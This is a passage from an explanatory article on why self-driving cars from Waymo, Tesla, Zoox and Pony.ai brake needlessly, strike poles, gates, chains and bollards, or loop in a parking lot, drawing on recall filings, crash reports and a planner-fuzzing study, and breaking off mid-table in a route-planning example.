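Zoox's reply would be more convincing if it included figures for how many of its hard stops were for a real hazard. Zoox gave NHTSA records of its hard braking, but the agency's closing document reports only the collisions. According to SlashGear, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the software detected something incorrectly. Zoox's statement that the two recalled problems had stopped could still be true, because the update dealt with particular situations involving cyclists and motorcyclists,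 and the drivers may have been describing others.

### Boxes beside an empty lane

Wan and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether a car with perfect perception would stop only for good reasons. They bypassed perception by giving the planner the exact position, size and type of every object, so any mistake had to come from the planner itself.

They tested three planners from two open-source driving systems: versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and one version of Autoware. They started with 40 simulated drives in eight common situations, such as following a lane or crossing at a stop sign. For each situation, they wrote down what should not make a car give up its manoeuvre. For example, a box or parked bicycle entirely off the road should not stop a car whose lane is clear.

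Their tool, PlanFuzz, then added objects to the scene and looked for arrangements that stopped the car anyway. If an object intruded on the lane, PlanFuzz moved it to the nearest permitted position. It ran the planner, measured how close the code came to stopping the car, and made small changes to the most promising arrangements. This measure made the search much faster than random trials. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool without these features found none in 24 hours.

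The search found nine flaws, and each of the three planners had at least two. The table groups flaws that involve similar situations.

| What the car was doing | What was nearby | Result | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following its lane | Objects just outside the lane | Permanent stop | Apollo, Autoware |
| Following its lane | Moving vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop | Autoware |
| Changing lanes | A vehicle close behind | Never changes lane | Apollo |
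| Passing a blocked lane | An object off the road, or something in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop | Apollo |
| Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | Apollo |
| Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Apollo |
| Crossing at a stop sign | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop | Apollo |

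The simplest of these flaws involves the safety margin around stationary objects, which is 0.4 metres in Apollo 5.0. If a cardboard box stands right beside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner subtracts 0.4 metres on both sides, leaving 1.9 metres. The car is 2.11 metres wide including its mirrors, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there. With Autoware's margin of 1.2 metres, two boxes can block a road up to 4.35 metres wide. When the researchers set up such a scene in a simulator, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later.

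Another flaw involves stop signs, where cars are supposed to go in the order they arrive. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles that got there first, but the area it checks is too large and can include a bicycle parked off the road. The car then waits for the bicycle to move.

Wan and colleagues trace most of the flaws to excessive caution, and one to what looks like a programming error. A fixed margin doesn't vary with how much harm a collision would do. Brushing against an empty box at walking pace does almost no harm, while standing still causes more disruption with every minute the car blocks the road. A human driver would creep through the gap. A planner could do the same if its margin shrank as the car slowed, at least for objects that aren't people.

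The study is limited as evidence about robotaxis. Apollo and Autoware used hand-written rules, and Waymo has since built far more of its system from trained models. The researchers also searched for arrangements that would stop the car, to learn whether an attacker could strand one with a couple of boxes. The nine flaws they found therefore don't show how often rubbish on a real roadside would stop a car by accident.

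Wan and colleagues point to a similar case on a public road, where traffic cones that weren't blocking the way held up a Waymo for more than ten minutes. They suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed its surroundings correctly, but they note that there was no official report on the cause. The car asked for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

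## Why did a robotaxi hit a telephone pole in Phoenix?

In the Phoenix crash of 21 May 2024, a Waymo taxi's software underestimated the danger ahead, the opposite of the error that makes a car brake for a shadow. The taxi was empty and on its way to Jericka Mitchell, a visitor who wanted to try the service. She heard the crash while she was waiting, according to 12News' *Waymo vehicle involved in Phoenix crash*.

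According to Waymo's crash report on file with NHTSA, the car was driving north along an alley at 11:47 a.m. in clear weather when its front hit a utility pole on the right. It was pulling over at 8 miles an hour. Waymo also stated that the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which a company intends its ADS to work, so the car was supposed to be able to handle alleys like this one.

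Wooden telephone poles lined both sides of the alley. They stood level with the road, not up on a kerb, and yellow stripes on both sides marked where vehicles should drive (Wessling, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, 2024). The road surface in such alleys can stretch all the way between the buildings on either side (Valdes-Dapena, *Waymo recalls driverless cars*, 2024). A human driver would have known from the stripes roughly where the poles began. But drivers often cross a painted line to stop at the side of a road, so a line doesn't rule out driving on the ground beyond it the way a kerb does.

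Accounts of the damage differ. Phoenix police called it minor, according to Hahne (2024, *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents*). Valdes-Dapena described the car as "severely damaged", and Hope (2024, *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole*) wrote that images showed significant damage. Waymo reported "some damage" and a tow. The pole had a small dent and stayed in service, according to a post on a safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024). A car at 8 miles an hour has about a fourteenth of the energy it has at 30, so the same mistake on a faster road could have been far worse.

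On 10 June Waymo filed a recall of 672 cars, its entire driverless fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. A recall is a formal safety repair filed with NHTSA, and for an ADS it is often just a software update. Waymo owned all the cars and had already finished the repair. Hope described an over-the-air update, but Wessling reported that engineers installed it at the depot. Waymo estimated that all 672 cars had the defect, and it listed production dates for the recalled system going back to March 2022. If the flaw was there from the start, the cars had driven with it for two years.

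### Four conditions for a crash

Waymo left the description of the cause blank in its recall report, but it listed four conditions that all had to be true at once for its cars to hit "a pole or pole-like permanent object". The list describes this type of crash in general, but the Phoenix crash presumably met all four conditions.

One condition for the crash was that the pole stood within the mapped boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface (the area the car treats as open to driving). A hard road edge is a map boundary that the car treats as its limit. On most streets, the kerb is an obvious place for that edge, and the poles stand behind it. The alley had no such edge on the map, so the strip with the poles counted as road. Waymo's map update adds the missing edges, which removes this condition.

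The crash also required the perception system to give the pole a low "damage score". Software can only score an object it has detected, so the car must have detected the pole, which would have returned dozens of lidar points from well down the alley. This doesn't establish whether the software recognised the object as a pole. Waymo told NHTSA only that its software update improves the response to poles and pole-like objects, while Wessling reported that it corrects the low score.

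For the car to hit the pole, the pole also had to be in its intended path, which Waymo said could happen when pulling over, for example. A car driving down the middle of the alley would have passed the badly scored poles without hitting them. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* takes the same view and adds that safety testing has to cover unusual manoeuvres as well as normal driving. Neither repair stops cars from pulling over near poles, though a hard edge should keep the planned path away from them.

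Finally, the crash could happen only if nothing else the car would avoid was near the pole. A van parked beside the pole, or a person leaning on it, would have made the taxi steer clear of the pole too. This condition is a matter of luck, and neither repair affects it.

*The waymo utility pole crash* asks how low scores for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests. The reason may be that a crash required all four conditions. Suppose the software scored every pole too low, one pole in a hundred lacked a hard edge, one in fifty of those was in the path of a car pulling over, and half of those had nothing else nearby. The car would then hit one of every 10,000 poles it passed. These numbers are invented, but they show how a map that is right nearly everywhere can hide a serious error in the software.

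### Why a car needs to estimate damage

A self-driving car that avoided every object would stop for every leaf. *Patent 3031728 Summary* (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2019), a Canadian patent that Waymo applied for, describes how self-driving cars had difficulty distinguishing objects they had to avoid from objects they could drive over, so they often stopped abruptly or swerved unnecessarily.

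Their answer is a classifier that estimates how "drivable" an object is. In its more detailed version, it has four categories:

- Objects the car can drive over, such as a plastic bag.
- Objects it can drive over if they pass between its wheels, such as a low piece of scrap metal.
- Objects it can't drive over, such as a brick.
- Objects it shouldn't drive over but that will probably move, such as a squirrel or a bird.

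The classifier gives a confidence value for each category. In one example, the car treats an object as drivable only if that value is above 90%.

The damage score may have been developed from this classifier or may be something quite different. Waymo hasn't published a definition or explained whether "damage" means damage to the car, the object or people.

Whatever the score measures, harm is hard to judge from an object's appearance. In crash reports filed with NHTSA, Waymo described damage to a car that made contact with cardboard debris, a standard example of something harmless. It also described a case in which debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

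One reason for the difficulty is that harm depends heavily on weight. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate the harm of a collision partly from how much it changes a vehicle's speed. When a car runs straight into something stationary, their formula reduces to

change in speed = car's speed × object's mass ÷ (car's mass + object's mass)

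For a car of 2,200 kilograms moving at 8 miles an hour, this gives:

| Object | Mass | Change in the car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cardboard box | 1 kg | Less than 0.01 mph |
| Full dustbin | 50 kg | 0.2 mph |
| Another car, free to roll | 2,200 kg | 4 mph |
| Pole fixed in the ground | In effect, unlimited | 8 mph |

The masses are illustrative. A pole that doesn't give way stops the car completely, so the impact is twice as severe as running into another car. Lidar and cameras don't measure an object's weight or whether it is fixed in the ground. A cardboard tube and a steel post of the same size and colour would produce nearly the same data, so the software has to infer the difference from what it has learned about such objects. A wrong inference can change the estimated harm a thousandfold.

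### How a low score can make a collision the cheapest option

The braking rule described earlier gives no penalty to a stop that turns out to be justified. A planner that compares whole paths must also count the time and possible discomfort of steering around a real obstacle. For each possible path, Geisslinger and colleagues add up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost progress towards the destination. Risk is again probability times harm. Other researchers also use this product, for example in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025).

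Waymo has not published its formula, so the example below uses invented numbers and a simplified version of this approach. A taxi is trying to pull over on the right, where a pole stands in the way. The table compares the total costs of its three options when the pole has the correct damage score of 100 and when it has a mistaken score of 1.

| Option | Discomfort and delay | Chance of hitting the pole | Total cost, score of 100 | Total cost, score of 1 |
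|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull straight over, through the pole | 0 | 95% | 95 | 0.95 |
| Steer around the pole and stop beyond it | 3 | 1% | 4 | 3.01 |
| Stop before the pole and block the alley | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

With the correct score, the taxi steers around the pole, which carries a penalty of 4. With the low score, driving into the pole carries the lowest penalty, less than 1, even though the software is 95% sure that the car will hit it. More lidar points or a sharper camera image wouldn't help, because they would only raise the 95% towards 100%, and even at 100% the penalty would be only 1.

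The score doesn't have to be as low as 1 for this to happen. Whenever it is below about 3.2, the planner chooses to drive into the pole, because the small gain in comfort and time outweighs the estimated damage. The limit depends on how much comfort and time a detour would sacrifice. When the taxi is driving down the middle of the alley, its path already misses the pole, so even a tiny score is enough to keep it there. When the taxi is pulling over, the planner favours moving towards the pole.

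The other two conditions fit the same calculation. If a dustbin with a score of 20 stood right beside the pole, pulling straight over would hit both, at a cost of 0.95 × 21, or about 20. The taxi would therefore steer around the bin and happen to miss the pole too. If the map has a hard edge in front of the pole, the pole's score doesn't matter because the planner discards that path before comparing costs.

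A planner can forbid a collision outright or only penalise it. *CaSCo* (Kumar, Liu and Sung, 2026) does both for a robot arm that reaches across a cluttered table. The arm may push movable objects aside, but the planner adds a penalty for each one it disturbs, which is low for a cardboard box and high for a glass bottle. Static obstacles have no penalty because the arm may never pass through them. If Waymo's planner had followed the same rule, and the software had recognised the telephone pole as fixed, the planner would have rejected any path through the pole, whatever its damage score.

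Planners for self-driving cars don't always treat road boundaries as absolute. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (2024) adds the harm of hitting the road boundary to the risks from other vehicles. A planner using this method might cross a boundary if the estimated risk of staying inside it were higher. Waymo's word "hard" suggests a limit that its planner can't weigh against other risks, but the company hasn't explained how its planner handles the edge.

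### What could have produced the low score?

Waymo hasn't explained the low score, so any answer is an inference. *The waymo utility pole crash* says the software correctly identified the utility pole, and suggests that its data wrongly marked every utility pole as "OK to hit". The post labels the wrong setting as speculation but presents the correct identification as fact, which goes further than anything in Waymo's report.

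The recall report lists the score as a separate condition, which is weak evidence that the score varied from one pole to another. If every pole had a low score, Waymo wouldn't have needed to list it, though a cautious lawyer might have done so anyway.

A score that varies could come from misclassifying an object. Cars in narrow alleys have to brush past weeds and overhanging branches, so the software needs to give some plants a low score. A weathered wooden pole looks a lot like a tree trunk, and if the software grouped trunks with foliage, it might have scored the pole as something that bends.

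The training data could also be responsible. Ferguson and colleagues suggest labelling objects automatically by watching traffic. An object counts as drivable if a vehicle drives over it, and as not drivable if a vehicle slows down or steers around it. This works well for bags and bricks, which lie in the lane. But drivers almost never have to swerve for a telephone pole, because poles usually stand off the road, so a classifier trained this way would have few examples of poles to learn from.

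The patent guards against this by not sending the classifier any object about as high as the bumper or taller, because a car should never drive over one. A telephone pole is far taller than that, so either Waymo's taxis worked differently by 2024 or the software had registered the pole as something much shorter. The patent also reserves the classifier for objects not already on the map. If Waymo kept a similar division, its engineers may have expected the map to deal with permanent objects such as poles, and the score to deal with debris. Neither would then have dealt with a pole that had no edge in front of it.

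If harm is defined narrowly, even a correctly identified pole would get a low score. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out property damage and count only injuries to people. By that measure, an empty taxi that hits a pole at 8 miles an hour does almost no harm. There is no sign that Waymo's score took account of empty seats, and the word "damage" suggests that it covered more than injuries. Still, engineers concerned mainly with injuries could easily give a slow collision with a pole too low a score.

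Waymo's wording fits a classification error or too little training data somewhat better than a single wrong setting for all poles. Correcting a setting would fix the car's response to every pole it recognises, but a classifier trained on more poles can still misjudge an unusual one.

### What the two repairs cover

Waymo began updating the map on the day of the crash. The new software started to reach the cars on 29 May, and by 6 June all of them had both updates. The repairs protect against different failures:

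| Object in the car's path | Does the software update help? | Does the map update help? |
|---|---|---|
| A mapped pole that the software recognises | Yes | Yes |
| A pole put up since the last map update | Yes | No |
| A mapped pole that the software takes for a plant | Perhaps not | Yes |
| An unmapped permanent object that doesn't look like a pole | Perhaps not | No |

These answers follow from Waymo's short descriptions of the repairs, not from published tests. For a mapped pole, the two updates back each other up. If the map lacked an edge at one pole in a hundred and the software misjudged one in a hundred, both would fail at only one in 10,000, assuming the failures were unrelated. But they could easily coincide, since a pole in an odd position or partly hidden by a bush might be both mapped incorrectly and misjudged by the car's software.

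The table's last row includes gates and chains, which can block a road without resembling a pole. The software update might cover some of them, depending on what Waymo meant by "pole-like", which it didn't define.

Sources disagree about whether the map was wrong. *the waymo utility pole crash* argues that there was no mapping error, because the whole surface of the alley was drivable apart from the poles, and that changing the map is "a workaround only". Waymo's spokesperson told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Waymo's filing said the new edges would "ensure that the map meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that parts of the old map did not. Both views can be partly right. The map didn't meet Waymo's standard, but if a car needs a map to avoid hitting a telephone pole, its software has a more basic problem.

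Hard edges also reduce the space a taxi can use. If an edge runs along a whole row of poles, the taxi can't use the gaps between them, even where there is plenty of room to stop. In a narrow alley, it might have to wait in the middle and block traffic, or send the passenger to another street. Short edges around each pole would preserve the gaps but require more precise mapping. Waymo hasn't said which kind it drew.

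In June 2026 another driverless Waymo hit a pole in Phoenix, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA. It had stopped partly inside a parking space to let a passenger out, then reversed into the pole at 1 mile an hour. A car backing into a parking space passes close to fixed objects, so misjudging the distance by a few centimetres would be enough to cause such a crash, even with a correct damage score. The crash therefore doesn't show that the 2024 repairs failed.

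## Do gates, chains and bollards cause the same error?

NHTSA had already been investigating Waymo for eight days when one of the company's taxis hit the pole in Phoenix. The agency opened the case on 13 May 2024 after 22 reports of unexpected driving, 17 of them crashes, according to its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, while others had entered construction zones or driven on the wrong side of the road. None of the reports mentioned an injury. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), sent to Waymo ten days after the case opened, listed 31 incidents, the last of them the Phoenix crash, and described several as collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

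The pole collision had the same outcome as the collisions with gates and chains, but not necessarily the same cause. The timing of Waymo's repairs suggests that the causes differed. All of its driverless cars had the pole update by 6 June 2024, but they kept hitting gates, and Waymo released further software for gates and chains that November.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the later repair and covers 1,212 driving systems running software older than the release of 7 November 2024. NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. The new software took until 26 December to reach the whole fleet, so the car in the last collision may or may not have had it. Waymo wrote that it was already working on the problem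 when the investigation began, and that the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but it gave no figure. It filed the recall on 12 May 2025, six months after the release, to meet its reporting obligations.

NHTSA cited both recalls when it closed the investigation in July 2025, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Those totals cover everything under investigation, not just gates and chains.

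As in the pole recall, Waymo left the cause blank. It wrote only that the collisions resulted from how its system detected the object or how it responded, which could mean almost any step from sensing to braking. It didn't mention the map, and it repaired only the software. A map would be of limited use here, since a property owner can put a chain up at night and take it down in the morning. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo how it deals with barriers that move after mapping.

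### Why lidar can miss a chain

A lidar sends out pulses in horizontal rows. Every row up to the top of a pole hits it, but a chain hangs roughly parallel to the rows, so the lidar can miss it if it falls between two of them.

Take a chain 2 centimetres thick across an entrance 5 metres wide, and a gate of the same width with five horizontal bars, each 4 centimetres thick. With the illustrative lidar used earlier for the gull and the pole, the average number of points is:

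| Object | 60 m | 30 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 0.3 m wide, lowest 3 m | 20 | 82 | 735 |
| Chain | 2 | 9 | 82 |
| Open-frame gate | 23 | 91 | 816 |

The average for the chain is misleading because a taut, level chain at 30 metres returns either 48 points or none. The rows are 10.5 centimetres apart at that distance, so the chance that one hits the chain is about one in five.

Most chains sag, and clustering software can break a sagging chain into several objects. If the middle hangs 30 centimetres below the ends, several rows cross the chain, but near the posts the crossings are about 44 centimetres apart. Software with the 32-centimetre joining distance that merged a dozen gulls into one object would report these points as separate specks, which are easy to mistake for noise.

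Each return from a chain is also weak because the laser beam widens as it travels. If the beam is 5 centimetres across when it reaches the chain, at least half of the light misses the chain and hits whatever is behind it.

The open-frame gate returns slightly more points than the pole, but very few for its size. If it is 1.5 metres tall, about 87% of the pulses aimed at it go through the gaps and reflect off the driveway behind it. Software that looks for solid surfaces could treat the entrance as open.

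Sparse lidar returns explain why a car might detect a chain late better than they explain why it would hit one. At 5 metres, the gaps between pulses are smaller than the chain's thickness, so at least one row should hit it. A car travelling at 6 miles an hour needs only 1.2 metres to stop gently, so it would have received those returns in time unless its own bodywork hid the chain from the lidar. If the chain wasn't hidden, the software must have discarded the returns or misjudged the chain. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the speeds of its chain collisions.

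### Gates that close on a passing car

Several of Waymo's gate collisions involved closing gates and had little to do with thin bars. In January 2024, a Waymo entered an apartment complex in Scottsdale at 10 miles an hour while an automatic gate was closing, and the gate hit its rear corner, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7058*. A month later in Los Angeles, the right side of another Waymo hit a gate that had started to close, the company wrote in NHTSA's *Report 30270-7308*. Both crashes were on the agency's original list. In August, after the pole repair, a gate in Scottsdale began closing as a Waymo approached and hit both passenger-side doors, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8602*.

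The damage was along the side or at the rear, which suggests that the cars had enough room when they reached the gate but ran out of it on the way through. This could happen with a sliding gate that closes at half a metre per second. Suppose the gate starts to move when the car is 10 metres away, heading for the middle of a 5-metre entrance at 10 miles an hour. A car 2.1 metres wide has 1.45 metres to spare on each side. When its nose arrives 2.2 seconds later, the gate has moved 1.1 metres and still clears the car by about 30 centimetres. But the car is 4.7 metres long and needs another second to get through. The gate hits it after about 0.7 seconds, around the rear door.

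A planner that treated the gate as stationary would have calculated that the gap was wide enough until the car was already in it. Forecasting the gate's movement would have given the car plenty of time to stop, because gentle braking from 10 miles an hour takes just over 3 metres. If the planner did treat the gate as stationary, the perception system detected the gate and the error was in judging whether a collision was coming.

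Barrier arms pose a similar problem. In Los Angeles in December 2024, a Waymo stopped for a closed arm, which then rose for another vehicle. The Waymo tried to follow it and hit the arm at 4 miles an hour, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9561*. The stop is good evidence that the car detected the closed arm, but its software may not have accounted for barriers that let only one vehicle through at a time. Waymo doesn't give this as the cause. In April 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta waited behind a car at a barrier and hit the arm after that car had gone through, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10561*. The new software had reached the whole fleet nearly four months earlier.

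### Chains and poles in Tesla's crash reports

Tesla's robotaxis, which have no lidar, have also hit chains. In September 2025 one turned left across two lanes of oncoming traffic into a parking lot in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 miles an hour, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-11687*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in May 2026 another turned right into a parking lot in Dallas at 5 miles an hour and hit "a thin metal chain" across the entrance.

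Tesla gave no cause for either crash. The simplest explanation is that the software missed the chain, which is a thin line against the ground and comes into full view only as the car finishes its turn. The software may instead have detected the chain but underestimated the harm of hitting it, an error similar to the low damage score in Phoenix. A chain weighs a few kilograms, but because its ends are fixed, it can stop a car far more abruptly than its weight suggests.

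*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists 17 of Tesla's crash reports, only one of which involves a pole. In January 2026, a robotaxi reached a blocked alley and reversed into a wooden electrical pole at 1 mile an hour. This looks more like a misjudged distance than the error behind the Phoenix crash of 2024. A misjudged distance may also explain why a Waymo reversed into a pole in June 2026.

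Remote operators were driving in two of the 17 crashes. One drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9. Electrek reports that a third remote operator hit a hidden tree stump in Houston in May 2026 while helping a car out of a dead end. These three collisions are weak evidence of whether Tesla's software would have avoided the objects by itself. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise its cars but don't drive them.

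NHTSA has also investigated low-speed crashes involving Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla driver-assistance feature that moves a parked car to its owner. *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), which closed the investigation on 3 April 2026, lists 17 reports about the feature. This is probably the investigation that *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) describes as covering parking-lot bollards, chains and gates.

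### The Austin bollards

In August 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped for a row of flexible plastic bollards and then hit them. Nobody was hurt. A passenger's video shows the Model Y, with nobody in the driver's seat, turning into a corner of an intersection that the bollards close off to traffic. The car stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited before pushing through the bollards, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026). Street View images show that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024.

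The repeated stops suggest that the software registered something in the way. The cause isn't public, and journalists have drawn different conclusions from the same video.

TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* suggests that mapping may be to blame. Unlike Waymo, Tesla doesn't use detailed stored maps, so its cars work out the road layout as they drive. Electrek thinks the car mistook the closed corner for a right-turn lane. A map made at any time in the previous two years could have shown that it wasn't one. This plausibly explains how the car got into the corner, but not why it drove out through the bollards.

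In *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, Potter attributes the error to perception, saying the system misread simple street hardware. The car stopped so often that the software almost certainly detected the posts at least some of the time. It might have detected them only intermittently, which would fit the stopping and creeping, or it might have misclassified them.

Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes a car that is stuck after a wrong turn, can't reverse out and tries to squeeze between two posts. Electrek reported that the car backed up, while Potter wrote that it didn't back out, but both can be right if it reversed only a little.

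A person may also have made the decision. TechRadar and Electrek note that the video doesn't show whether a remote operator was involved. The long wait would fit with the car calling for help, and Tesla's operators sometimes drive the cars. If Tesla files a crash report, the entry for driver type could show whether an operator was driving. Tesla listed a remote operator in that entry for the Houston tree stump.

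The video doesn't establish Electrek's claim that the car "can’t tell plastic from concrete". If the claim is true, the same behaviour would be dangerous in front of a rigid bollard, but the software may have correctly identified the posts as soft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner gives pushing over a plastic post a penalty of 5 and adds a penalty of 1 for every ten seconds the car stands still. After 50 seconds, the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for hitting the post. The car would then stop, wait and drive through, even with an accurate estimate of the damage.

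Such a planner would not account for what the posts are for. In its second letter to Waymo, NHTSA counted gates and chains as traffic control devices, like signs and signals, when their purpose is to control traffic. Even if a plastic post at the edge of a closed corner would barely damage a bumper, it has the same purpose, because it marks where drivers should not go.

### A sign that perception didn't miss

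On 28 October 2021, a driverless test car operated by Pony.ai, a Chinese-American robotaxi company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a turn in Fremont, California. The crash outwardly resembled the one in Phoenix. The company's March 2022 recall filing, which covered three vehicles, doesn't attribute it to a perception error. A diagnostic check in the planning software had wrongly indicated a mismatch in the car's location, and the ADS shut down. Because the false positive concerned the car's location and not an object on the road, better recognition of signs would not have prevented the crash.

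### Which collisions belong together?

The table compares the main cases. Its last column is an outside interpretation, except for Phoenix and Pony.ai, where it follows from the companies' recall filings.

| Object and place | Speed | System | Company's stated cause | Likely place of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, Phoenix, 2024 | 8 mph | Waymo | Low damage score, no hard edge on the map | Judgement of harm, map |
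| Closing gates, Scottsdale and Los Angeles, 2024 | 8–10 mph | Waymo | Detection or response | Judging whether a collision was coming |
| Barrier arm, Los Angeles, 2024 | 4 mph | Waymo | Detection or response | Judging whether a collision was coming |
| Chains, Austin and Dallas, 2025–26 | 5–6 mph | Tesla | None given | Sensing, classification or judgement of harm |
| Wooden pole, Austin, 2026 | 1 mph, reversing | Tesla | None given | Distance at close range |
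| Flexible bollards, Austin, 2026 | Not published | Tesla | None given | Road layout, then unknown |
| Traffic sign, Fremont, 2021 | Not listed here | Pony.ai | False alarm in a diagnostic check | System shutdown |

The closing gates and the barrier arm are the clearest group, because in each case the way was briefly open and the car misjudged how long it would stay open. The Phoenix case is different because it involved a telephone pole, which doesn't move.

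The chain collisions could have the same cause as the Phoenix pole collision, but only if the software detected the chains and underestimated the harm of hitting them. If it missed them, the chains and the pole are alike only in being fixed and narrow. Waymo's phrase "detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" allows for either explanation of its own chain collisions, and Tesla's reports don't cover the question.

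As in Phoenix, the car in Austin probably detected the bollards and drove into them anyway. But the Phoenix software scored a dangerous object too low, whereas a low score would have been correct for a flexible plastic post.

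## Why did a robotaxi circle a parking lot on the way to an airport?

On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, was riding in a Waymo to Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport for a flight home when the car began circling a parking lot. It didn't hit anything or brake for a hazard that wasn't there. Johns told Bacon that he was starting to feel dizzy by the fourth loop, and he wrote on LinkedIn that he counted eight.

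Johns hadn't called for help. A support agent spoke to him over the car's speakers because Waymo had received a notification of a possible routing issue. She asked him to open the Waymo app, which annoyed him because he saw the problem as "between you and the car, not my phone", as he told Lake (2025) in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. She said she couldn't control the car herself but was trying to pull it over. Two screens in the car then showed that it was pausing the ride and looking for a place to stop.

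Waymo puts the delay at just over five minutes, which is about 40 seconds a lap. Johns estimated five to seven minutes. The car then took him to the airport, and Waymo didn't charge him.

Waymo later fixed the "looping event" in a regularly scheduled software update, according to Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy*. Waymo didn't answer when Ars Technica asked whether the update changed the routing only at that spot or fixed a more general problem. Johns's spokesperson said nobody had explained the cause to him.

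### Was it an airport parking lot?

The parking lot was probably not at the airport, although some reports put it there. Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* places the lot at Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport but credits its information to Fox Business, which places the ride in Scottsdale, a neighboring city. Johns, the passenger, suspected that the airport's layout had confused the car, according to ABC30's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025). Carscoops mistakenly put the ride in Los Angeles, as did an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Driven Taxi Malfunctions, Traps Passenger in Los Angeles* (2025), which also misnames Johns as Mike Jones.

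The parking lot's location is better supported as Scottsdale than as the airport. The best evidence is Waymo's statement to Ars Technica that the loop happened near the pickup location, since a passenger going to an airport normally gets in away from the airport. *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*, from the local television station ABC15, also reports a roundabout in a Scottsdale parking lot. Lake describes it as a Hertz lot, which leaves a little doubt, because car rental companies also have lots at airports and a traveller might return a car there and take a taxi to the terminal. But Lake doesn't place the lot at the airport.

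Johns caught his flight, although his LinkedIn post originally said he had missed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) repeated the error until the paper corrected it on 6 January. Syndicated copies of the first version, such as Wiley's *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*, still contain the error.

How the loop ended is less clear. Waymo said its agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue". CW Omaha reports that Johns stopped the car through the app on Waymo's instructions, while ABC30 reports that he "figured out a fix". The Autopian, a car website that found the coverage overblown, notes that in the video the car stops within seconds of Johns asking the agent to stop it. It adds that he could have pressed the "pull over" button in the app or on the rear screen at any time. His spokesperson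 said Johns didn't know about the button when the agent came on.

These accounts are compatible if the car stopped because of a pull-over command, whoever sent it. The messages on the screens fit that explanation. A pull-over command would also interrupt a loop caused by the route to the airport, because it replaces the destination with the nearest safe place to stop.

### How a route planner can go round in circles

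Waymo hasn't published the cause, so the mechanism described here is only a possibility. It requires no more than an ordinary route planner and a short memory.

A route planner stores the road network as a graph, with points for junctions and links for the stretches of road between them. Each link has a weight, usually the expected travel time. The planner finds the path to the destination with the lowest total weight, and it recalculates as the car moves or the weights change.

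If something blocks a link, the planner gives that link a penalty when choosing routes. The penalty has to expire because blockages clear, as when a delivery lorry drives off, and a car that kept every penalty would avoid more and more roads that had reopened. But a penalty that expires too soon can trap the car in a loop.

In an example with invented numbers, a parking lot has a one-way ring road that takes 40 seconds to drive round. The trip to the airport from exit A takes 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds. Exit B is 20 seconds farther round the ring and opens onto the wrong side of a divided road, so the trip from there takes 1,440 seconds. When the car reaches exit A, its software classifies the exit as blocked and adds a 600-second penalty to the estimated trip time through it. The penalty expires after 15 seconds.

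| Seconds since first reaching exit A | Penalty on exit A | Cost of leaving by A | Cost of leaving by B | Cheaper exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1,800 | 1,460 | B |
| 10 | Yes | 1,830 | 1,450 | B |
| 15 | Expired | 1,225 | 1,445 | A |
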